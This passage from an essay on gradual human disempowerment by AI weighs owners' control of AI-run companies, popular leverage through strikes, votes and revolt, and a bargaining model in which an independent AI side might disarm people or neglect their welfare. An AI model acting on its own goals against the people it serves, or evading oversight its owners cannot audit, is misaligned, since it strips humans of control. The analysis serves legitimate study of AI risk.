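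The owner still has the legal right to overrule any of these decisions but doesn't know which ones to overrule. The owner could ask a second AI system to check the first, but would then have to trust the second. Replacing the system might not help much. If the human managers left years ago, the only available replacement is another AI system, which may run the company in much the same way.

However, owners who can't follow an AI's reasoning lose power only if its decisions differ from what they would want. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning has still chosen the operation and usually benefits from it. AI could make companies easier to supervise, since it can record every decision for auditors to search, while human managers rarely write down their real reasons. The danger therefore depends on whether the systems' goals are wrong in ways that auditors can't detect from the records.

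### Would people still own the profits?

Shareholders already own companies they know almost nothing about. Someone with an index fund owns a small part of hundreds of businesses and receives the dividends, even if they couldn't name most of the directors. If AI ran those businesses, the profits would still belong to people, who could spend them on whatever they liked. The AI systems would end up with everything only if something also stopped the owners from spending their money.

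Human owners could lose control of AI-run companies in a few ways. A company could keep reinvesting its profits by persuading its shareholders every year that it was too early to pay a dividend. Companies could own each other, in an arrangement that would let software control a business with no human owners. Or, as in Critch's production web scenario, competition could prevent any single owner from stopping the harm the companies cause.

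These all seem less likely than the owners simply getting very rich. Shareholders who want dividends can replace the directors, and a politician could win many votes by promising to tax companies that pay nobody. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect power to go to people rather than machines, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares or whose shares carry no real vote.

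### Shares without votes

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing separates profits from votes almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the company's five classes of shares, of which these four matter here:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
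| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | None |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Anthropic acknowledges in the filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders' votes will usually make no difference. A majority of the founders decides how to vote their single share, so four founders who agree can win nearly any shareholder vote. If there is no majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The trust currently has four members and has no end date.

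The founders can keep this control while owning little of the company's stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 847 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. If they give away the 80% of their shares that each has pledged, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote.

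There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Investors who wanted higher profits could otherwise force it to drop expensive safety measures. But the arrangement also protects the founders' bad decisions, because only the trust, which chooses most of the directors, has the votes to overrule them.

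Anthropic is not unusual in planning to give its founders shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap also hold such shares. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse them. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4.

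### Who owns the shares?

Even if every share had an equal vote, a small part of the population would have most of the votes. The richest 1% of Americans own more than half of the country's stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Duprey's *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026) reports that they own 88 times as much stock as the entire bottom half of the population. Since the bottom half contains 50 times as many people, the average person in the top 1% owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average person in the bottom half.

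Retirement accounts spread ownership more widely than some figures suggest. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58% of families owned shares in some form, including through retirement accounts. But people who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

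Few families own enough shares to live on if their wages disappeared. In 2025, 19% of American families owned stocks directly, and a typical holding was worth $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). At a return of 4%, that pays $1,200 a year, or $12,000 if AI made the shares worth ten times as much. A household with $1 million in stocks would get $40,000 a year at the same return, but it is already wealthier than about four in five American families.

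## What gives people leverage over companies and governments?

People who own few shares can still put pressure on companies and governments. They can stop working, shop elsewhere, refuse to pay taxes or fight, vote officials out and, as a last resort, revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served ordinary people mainly because they needed those people's work and cooperation. History partly supports this. European elites gave poorer men the vote mostly when they feared revolution or were fighting wars with conscripts. But people have often kept their rights long after those pressures eased.

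### Seven sources of leverage

| Source | What the other side stands to lose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Output and sales | The employer can find replacements |
| Refusal and whistleblowing by staff | Skills, obedience or secrecy | Few staff join in, or nobody acts on what they reveal |
| Consumer choice | Sales | Customers have no good alternative, or little money |
| Taxes | Revenue | The state has other income |
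| Military service | Soldiers who are willing to fight | The army doesn't need conscripts |
| Votes | Office | Every serious candidate offers the same policy |
| Revolt | Property, office or even life | The security forces stay loyal |

A strike works best when the employer can't easily replace the strikers. In 2023, American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it. In 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on an illegal strike, and President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving without them.

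Staff can also refuse to do particular work. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. OpenAI's staff had much more leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave because the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. But they used their leverage against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so powerful staff don't always make a company more accountable.

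Whistleblowers give information to people who have leverage of their own. In 2021, Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents, and after newspapers reported on the documents, the company paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. Her disclosures would have achieved much less if no newspaper, regulator or court had been interested.

Boycotts and tax refusals need many people, because a company or government hardly notices the loss of one person's bus fare or tax payment. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses in 1955, they made up about three-quarters of the passengers. They stayed off the buses for 381 days, but the city desegregated the buses only after the residents had also won in the Supreme Court. In Britain, millions of people refused to pay the poll tax of 1990, and the government replaced it.

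### Did economies and states serve people because they needed them?

People who vote, strike or boycott are trying to change what a company or government does. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit influence. They think it has mattered less than implicit alignment, in which economies and states serve the people they depend on even when nobody is applying pressure.

In the economy, for example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn a living. The customer can afford it because they have also earned money by doing something useful. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer's welfare. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so most businesses have to produce things that people want.

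This works only for people who have money. During the famine of the 1840s, about a million people died in Ireland while the country kept exporting food, partly because hungry families couldn't outbid buyers abroad.

People have leverage when others need them, can't easily replace them and can't force them to cooperate. The American South depended on enslaved people's labour, but slaveholders used violence to stop them from withholding it. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have little political influence because employers can send them home and hire others.

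States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even democratic governments couldn't collect taxes or keep order if most people didn't comply voluntarily. A dictator also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. He argued that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get, and that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies.

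Kulveit and colleagues see South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Both dictatorships had to invest in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies about two generations later. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains the same countries differently. Both governments feared communist revolution and redistributed farmland around 1950, including half of all agricultural land in South Korea. This made the countries more equal and may have helped the dictators stay in power longer. The two accounts are compatible, but they show how easily one case can support several theories.

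### Why would an elite share power?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich people who controlled the government gave the vote to poor people, who wanted to tax them, because nobody would have believed an offer of money instead. The elite would have kept power, so they could have stopped paying once the danger of revolution had passed.

In their model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some years, perhaps because a recession or a lost war has weakened the government. A revolution gives them the country's wealth but destroys much of it. The elite can respond to a threat with payments or with the vote, and the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. Payments are enough to prevent a revolution if

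N + T × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ R

Here N is a poor person's yearly income without payments, T is the largest yearly payment the elite can make, and R is what the poor person would have each year after a revolution. q is the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and β, between 0 and 1, is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. If the poor can vote, they can set taxes themselves and each get N + T every year.

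Suppose N is $100, T is $90, R is $150 and β is 0.95. If revolt is possible in 80% of years, the elite will have to pay in most years, so its offer is worth about $173 a year and the poor accept it. If revolt is possible in only 20% of years, the offer is worth about $122, and the poor would do better to revolt. The elite then has to give them the vote, which is worth $190 a year. In this example, the poor accept the offer only if revolt is possible in at least about 53% of years.

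So people who can often threaten the elite get money, while people who can only rarely threaten it get the vote. This might explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state before it was fully democratic. There is also some evidence from Russia. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) found that peasants received less representation in the new local assemblies of 1864 in districts where they had rebelled more often.

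The exact dividing line is less reliable. Acemoglu and Robinson revised the result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). The original version omits a case near the line, in which the elite could pay the poor this time and give them the vote only if another threat arose. The poor might accept this because a later vote is worth more to them than occasional payments.

Ova (2026), an independent researcher, suggests in *Crisis without Collapse* that a threat of revolt may pass because people get used to lower living standards. In Ova's model, a sudden fall in living standards makes revolt possible for roughly four to nine years. That estimate depends on how quickly people adapt and isn't based on a count of actual revolutions, but it shows why a government might try to wait out the threat.

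The model only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. Its elite doesn't employ the poor or need them for anything, and gives up power only because the poor could take its property. On this account, people without jobs could still win concessions if they were able to revolt, which would depend partly on how well governments can watch and police them. But if people who live on handouts can neither revolt nor vote the government out, nothing in the model makes the government keep paying them.

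### The vote in Europe, 1820 to 1938

Britain's history fits the model reasonably well. Riots and protests preceded the Reform Act of 1832, after which about 813,000 people could vote in a population of roughly 24 million. The reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed riots in Hyde Park in 1866.

However, historians can read the same events differently. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1832, as saying he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and make other errors with the evidence. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have backed the 1867 reform to win votes. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and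 by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. His party also lost the next election, though politicians can misjudge what will help them.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, point out that standard models do not easily explain peaceful extensions of the vote. They suggest that parts of the elite wanted governments to spend on things like clean water instead of on favours for a few supporters, and that a larger electorate would push politicians to do so. If so, some elites shared power because they expected to benefit.

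It is hard to test whether fear of revolution caused reform, because nobody can directly measure a revolution that didn't happen. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy for the threat at home. News of an uprising in Paris could encourage radicals in Copenhagen and frighten the Danish king, even if nothing had changed in Denmark. The main analysis compares 16 major revolutionary events between 1820 and 1938 with changes in the right to vote in 12 Western European countries.

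One more revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%, which would take a country's chance of reform from 3% in a normal year to about 5%. These effects are modest for a single event, but several countries had revolutions in 1848, and past extensions of the vote tended to last. Reform was more likely in countries closer to the revolution, as we would expect if it spread through fear or example. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link between threats and democratic change in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007.

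Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen tried to control for this by counting influential liberal writers in each country, and they still found an effect of revolutions. But that count is a crude measure of how many people had come to believe in democracy. Aidt and Jensen also acknowledge that revolutions abroad may have helped reformers inside the elite win arguments they were already having.

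Aidt and Jensen also found that elites in more unequal countries were less likely to respond to revolutions abroad by extending the vote. Their explanation is that these elites had more to lose from democracy, so they looked for alternatives such as repression. This is worrying for a future in which wealth is more concentrated, though the result is less certain than the main one because the inequality data cover only some of the countries.

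### Soldiers and the vote

Governments also extended the vote when they needed men to fight. *War and endogenous democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to fight hard, so rulers have to offer them something in return.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this with data from around the world since 1817. They looked at countries where some men still couldn't vote and estimated the chance that a government would extend the vote to more of them in a given year:

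| Situation | Yearly chance of extending the vote |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in war or peace | about 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription during a war | 11.9% |

These figures imply about a 40% chance of reform over a four-year war in a country with conscription and 6% in one without. The estimates are based on only 47 extensions of the vote. Wars also bring higher taxes, shortages and sometimes defeat, any of which could push a government towards reform.

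Rulers may have extended the vote to reward conscripts, or because they feared that armed men would turn on them. Ingesson and colleagues favour the first explanation, because conscription had no clear effect on other democratic reforms, such as making the government answer to parliament. In 1917, for example, Canada needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription had little popular support, so the government gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses.

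The vote didn't always give soldiers much power. Ingesson and colleagues count the German Empire, which gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, as a case of conscription leading to reform. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that parliament couldn't choose ministers or discuss foreign policy, and that landlords controlled the votes of many rural people. In their view, German democracy began only in 1919, when the government faced revolution.

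Soldiers who refuse orders can sometimes stop a coup. French conscripts did this in the early 1960s, when officers tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle. Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception, because conscript armies were no less likely than professional ones to overthrow democratic governments. In Chile, conscripts helped carry out the coup of 1973. Refusing alone is dangerous, and an army makes it hard for soldiers to coordinate without their officers.

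### The resource curse

If states serve their people because they need them, a state with another source of income should serve its people less. Political scientists have looked for this effect in countries that depend on oil and other natural resources, and they call the harm such wealth can do the "resource curse."

Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He found some support for three explanations:

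- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands.
- They can afford larger security forces.
- Their people are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that help workers organise.

According to Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political effect of oil has appeared mainly since about 1980. Many governments nationalised their oil industries during the 1970s, which sent much more of the oil money directly to rulers.

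Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states might differ from other countries in ways that oil didn't cause. For example, a weak dictatorship may rely on oil because it never managed to build other industries. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the 19th century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. On average, they didn't, and some results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

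Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. When they reanalysed the data, oil did seem to keep dictators in power after the nationalisations. The disagreement is partly about whether evidence from before the 1970s should count. The later period is more relevant to AI because it includes governments that could live on resource income without sharing most of it with foreign companies. But it is short, and many of the oil states in it are neighbours with similar histories, so it can't settle the question.

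Norway is usually the main counterexample. The dates fit the idea that its democracy survived because strong institutions came before the oil money. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, but companies didn't find large amounts of oil there until 1969. The government puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return, which it now estimates at 3% a year.

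But Norway has also never stopped needing its people, since most adults work and the government taxes them heavily.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine predict a similar problem with AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Companies and governments invest in people partly because skilled, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI produced most of the wealth, they would get a better return from data centres than from schools. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate more senior jobs, so workers would gradually lose economic value.

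AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because an oil state still needs teachers, shopkeepers, officials and soldiers, and AI might eventually do much of their work. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they would depend on a state they once paid for, and Kulveit and colleagues add that this gives the government economic leverage over them.

The comparison with oil states is weaker in other ways. Many oil states had few democratic institutions when the money arrived, while most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which already has elections and independent courts. Oil governments usually own the oil, but AI profits would go first to private companies. A government that got most of its revenue from five companies might fear those companies more than its voters. That would also weaken democracy, but by giving power to the companies' owners rather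 than by making politicians independent of everyone.

### Rights that outlast their causes

Many political scientists would say this account leaves out norms and institutions. People may support equal rights because they believe in them. Once a constitution, courts and competing parties exist, a politician who tries to remove those rights also faces opposition from people who have no personal stake.

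Pensioners, for example, mostly don't work or serve in the army and are unlikely to revolt, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. About three-quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. When President George W. Bush tried in 2005 to let workers move part of their Social Security contributions into private accounts, he had to give up, even though his party controlled Congress.

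People who receive money from the state can still have political influence. Andrea Louise Campbell (2003) found in *How Policies Make Citizens* that Social Security helped turn older Americans into the country's most politically active age group by giving them income, free time and a shared interest to defend. People living on an AI-funded income might organise in the same way.

Pensioners aren't a perfect test, though. Younger workers expect to become pensioners themselves and have paid into the pension system, so they have reasons to protect it. Many pensioners also own homes and have savings. A whole population without work would have no large group of workers on its side.

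Women's suffrage is better evidence that values matter. British women won the vote in stages, in 1918 and 1928, and Acemoglu and Robinson mostly credit changing attitudes. The suffragettes bombed buildings and cut telegraph lines, but they didn't seriously threaten to overthrow the government. Ingesson and colleagues give more credit to women's work during the First World War, so even here, values may not be the whole explanation.

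Countries with similar economies can also treat people very differently. Ova compares inequality in 2019 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. Before taxes and benefits, the United States and Finland were almost equally unequal, at 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395 and 0.273. According to Ova, pensions and employment patterns partly explain why the first two figures are so close. Finland's greater redistribution could reflect its values, but it could also reflect its workers' leverage, since more than half of them belong to a union, compared with about a tenth of American workers.

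### How much each view explains

Fear of revolt is the best explanation for when poorer European men got the vote. The need for soldiers explains some of the wartime extensions of the vote. The effect of the need for workers is harder to isolate, because industrialisation brought people together in cities, where they could both strike and riot. Norms and institutions explain women's suffrage, pensioners' influence and Norway's success with oil better than these pressures do.

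Most of this evidence is about how people gained rights, but the worry about AI is that they will lose them. The end of conscription shows that a right can survive the loss of one of the reasons for granting it. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and France and Germany later did the same, but none of them took away the vote. Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that democracies without conscription were more likely to collapse.

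These states still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and still employed people to apply the law. A court ruling protects someone only if officials and police obey it, and norms restrain a government partly because its staff share them. If AI replaced most of those officials and police, a government could ignore a widely held norm without asking many people to break it. Every democracy so far has needed most of its population, so nobody knows how long norms alone would protect people.

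Duvenaud compares ordinary people's prospects to those of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost power slowly. The House of Lords could still block most laws until 1911, and many families kept their estates for much longer. This suggests that people who are no longer needed could keep their formal rights for decades. But unlike the aristocrats, who were a small minority as more people gained the vote, people without work might be most of the electorate.

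## What happens to that leverage when people's work is no longer needed?

If companies and governments stop needing most people's work, those people will be protected only if they can still do serious damage or if whoever is in control cares about them. Aydin Mohseni (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, using a model of bargaining between people and AI. The model also shows how people could end up worse off while others still depend on much of their work. For now, American employers still need people, although employees' share of national income is at a record low.

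### How people can lose from a bargain

What each side gets from a bargain depends on what it would have without a deal, which economists call its disagreement point. A worker with a year's savings can hold out for better pay than one about to miss the rent. If one side can hurt the other, refusing a deal can leave the weaker side worse off than before the two met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" prefers paying to having the shop burnt down, but was better off before the gang arrived.

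Mohseni argues that people could end up in a similar position with AI. Both sides could prefer a peaceful bargain to a fight, but people could still be worse off than they were before AI.

The model has two sides, people and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. But if AI remains a tool, Mohseni notes, the stronger side is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. That version fits AI-run companies better, because human owners would probably still collect the profits. The result depends mainly on four quantities:

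| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Independence | How productive the stronger side would be without people's cooperation, as a fraction of how productive it is with it |
| γ (gamma) | Damage | The output that people could cost the stronger side if talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| x_h | People's needs | The share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI |
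| α (alpha) | Care | The weight that the stronger side gives to people's welfare rather than its own goals, from 0 to 1 |

### The model in symbols

All the land, energy, materials and other resources in the world add up to 1. People get a share x and the stronger side keeps the rest. People's welfare is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−s × x)

where s is how productive resources are in people's hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which lets people reach the same welfare with fewer resources, so x_h = 1/s. If s is 5, they need a share of 0.2.

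The stronger side produces κ × (1 − x) with people's cooperation and θ × κ × (1 − x) without it. κ (kappa) is its capability, or how much it can produce from a unit of resources. People can cooperate only if they get enough to stay fed, housed and productive, and the examples here assume that this takes a share of no more than 0.2. The stronger side chooses between its own output and people's welfare according to how much it cares:

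payoff = (1 − α) × output + α × u(x)

Suppose first that it doesn't care at all and that people can't do any damage. If it took everything and worked alone, it would produce θ × κ. With people's help it produces κ × (1 − x), which is more only if x is less than 1 − θ. An exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − x_h

With s = 5, this means that θ must be below 0.8. If people can also do damage, they can use the threat of it to get more, and the condition becomes θ < 1 − x_h + γ. The table shows what this means as independence grows:

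| Independence (θ) | Largest share that exchange can give people | Damage people must be able to do to keep a share of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than a tenth of output |
| 1 | 0 | More than a fifth of output |

At θ = 0.9, people who relied on exchange alone would get at most 62% of their old welfare. The condition for the exchange to continue doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with and without people. AI could therefore become 100 times as capable without ending the exchange, as long as it still depended on people to the same degree.

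But even if a good deal is possible, people might not get it. If θ is 0, the stronger side can produce nothing without people, but it might still be able to hold out much longer than they can. It would then have to offer them only slightly more than they would have if talks failed, as long as that keeps them working. If failed talks would halve people's welfare, they might have to accept about half of what they had before AI.

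Mohseni illustrates this with a path along which AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, with s = 3. Exchange could in principle protect people until AI's independence reached about 0.67, but their welfare falls below its old level at about 0.34. Mohseni doesn't present the path as a forecast, but it is a good reason not to assume that people are safe until AI can do everything.

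### Damage and care

Once θ reaches 1, a strike has no effect, and people must be able to destroy or block more than a fifth of output in some other way. Mohseni expects this to get harder as AI improves. For example, people who can destroy 5 units of output can destroy half of the total when κ is 10, but only a twentieth when κ is 100.

Some kinds of damage would grow with the economy, though. A national power cut stops a rich economy as completely as a poor one, so people who could still cut off the electricity might keep their leverage for a long time. But an agreement that rests only on threats is unstable, because the stronger side would be better off without people and so has a strong reason to disarm them.

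If people can't do any damage either, only care protects them. At full independence, the stronger side's care must be at least

α = κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + 0.63)

With s = 5, the required level of care is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. If the stronger side also has all the bargaining power, these figures rise to 0.84 and 0.98. More capability requires more care because leaving people a fifth of the resources reduces the stronger side's output by 2 units when κ is 10 and by 20 when κ is 100, while people gain 0.63 in both cases.

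These values of α depend on the units in which the model measures output and welfare, so they don't mean that a company's owners would have to be 97% altruistic in any ordinary sense. The important result is that the required care keeps rising towards 1 if each unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to the stronger side.

### Why leverage requires a chokepoint

So far, the model has treated people as a single group that can withdraw all its work at once, but real workers compete with each other. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same help from two or more identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the help.

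Suppose a company needs one group of technicians to keep its data centres running, and two equally skilled groups could do the job. Each technician earned $60,000 before AI and would get $20,000 in state support without the job. If one group asks for $50,000 each, the other can win the work by asking for $49,000, and the groups keep undercutting each other until pay falls to about $20,000, even if the data centres earn the company billions.

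The technicians would do much better if they bargained together, because they would then control a chokepoint, an input that others need and can't get elsewhere. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, and after three days employers offered them a 62% pay rise over six years. The strikers were a tiny part of the American workforce, but importers had no easy way to bring in goods without them.

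The result assumes a single buyer. Today many employers compete for workers, which is why most people earn more than the minimum they would accept. Mohseni also considers competing buyers, and finds that rival AIs could bid people's share up to 1 − θ but no further. If θ were 0.9, competition could raise people's share to at most 0.1, half of what they need in the example.

As AI takes over more work, leverage could move from workers to whoever controls chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing power that AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until AI is 92% independent, even if no one cares about its welfare. When AI is only half independent, everyone else already needs a level of care (α) of 0.81 to be better off than before AI.

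Much of that gap comes from other assumptions. Mohseni assumes that the elite has more than twice as much bargaining power as everyone else, and that in a breakdown the elite would lose 20% of its welfare while the rest of the population would lose 80%. If both groups had the elite's advantages, neither would need any care at that point. These are plausible assumptions about how people who own data centres differ from people who don't.

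### Would comparative advantage keep people in work?

Economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at everything. He relies on the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that everyone should do the work they are best at compared with the other things they could do.

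In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200. Although the AI is five times as good a doctor, it makes sense to use it as an engineer and let the human see the patient. As AI makes society richer, the patient may be able to pay the doctor much more than today.

This works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power might be such a limit, because people don't need it to live. But if AI's owners can easily turn energy and land into more computing power, they could outbid people for energy and land. Smith compares this to the fate of horses. They were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but they took up city land and human attention that had become more valuable elsewhere. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026,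 he said it could be read as a case for some legal limit on data centres.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes a more fundamental objection in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while AI produced more and more of everything else, and growth would stall. It therefore eventually becomes worthwhile to use AI for all bottleneck work, though people might still help with it.

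In Restrepo's model, people keep jobs and on average earn more than they did before AI could do their work. But no employer pays a person more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and as computing power grows without limit, workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

This means strikes could become much less disruptive even if wages don't fall. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing power, and the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power. People then earn half of all income, and output would fall by half if they all stopped working. If computing power grows to 10,000 units, their wages stay the same, but a general strike would reduce output by only about 1%.

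So even if Smith is right about wages, people could lose most of their leverage. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means θ is below 1, but people need θ to be below 1 − x_h. They also need a chokepoint to be sure of getting the value they add.

Wages might give workers little warning that they are losing leverage. Smith describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human work remains highly valuable until machines take over the last task that only people could do. Wages then fall suddenly, though not to zero. If a union waited for wages to fall before it acted, its strikes might already have stopped working.

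### Would people be cheap to support?

As Christiano pointed out, supporting everyone might take only a tiny part of a much larger economy. Growth helps in the model. If capability rises from 10 to 100 and people's productivity s rises just as fast, from 5 to 50, people need only 2% of resources, and the minimum α stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97.

But a low price alone doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, calculates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send people $77 just because he can afford to. They couldn't get $77 by selling him a biscuit either, because he can buy one for much less elsewhere.

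Arnault helps support millions of strangers, but largely because France taxes him. The example fits Mohseni's view that the weaker side needs leverage or care, no matter how rich the stronger side is.

The stronger side might also eventually want little more than it has. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that some unintended AI preferences take few resources to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them can create needless conflict. If extra capability didn't make resources more valuable to the stronger side, much less care would be enough. With κ fixed at 1 and s = 5, the minimum α is about 0.24.

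Mohseni finds a similar difference across thousands of combinations of assumptions. When the stronger side was highly independent, had a strong bargaining position and could badly hurt people, the median α required was 0.98 if its appetite grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

Whether human owners ever have enough money depends a lot on what they want it for. Those who want comfort will probably be satisfied at some point, since someone with $100 billion gets little extra pleasure from another billion. But an owner who is competing for control of an industry or a government may want the next billion as much as the last, because a rival would otherwise use it.

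A stronger side that needs nothing from people can still harm them without intending to, by outbidding them for land, energy or materials. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. The stronger side might also leave people alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would lose nothing if it wanted none of these resources.

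### Could law replace leverage?

The economist Robin Hanson compares living with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he writes that retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If robots relied on the same law to keep the peace with each other and with people, they would have a reason not to weaken it, and people could live well on what they owned.

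In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes a related case for giving AI systems some legal rights. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it could own property and trade, it would get more paperclips by obeying the law than by stealing, since a thief risks being shut down. This is persuasive while the authorities can catch the thief, but much less so for an AI, or an owner with a large AI workforce, that could outwit or overpower them.

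Mohseni replies that law doesn't remove the need for care, because somebody has to enforce it. People can do that only if they have enough leverage, and if AI does it, enforcement depends on the goals of that AI or of whoever controls it.

Powerful people can also uphold strict laws among themselves while denying others the protection of those laws. American settlers respected one another's land titles while they took land from Native Americans. Even a law that protected everyone's property equally would do little for people who own almost nothing.

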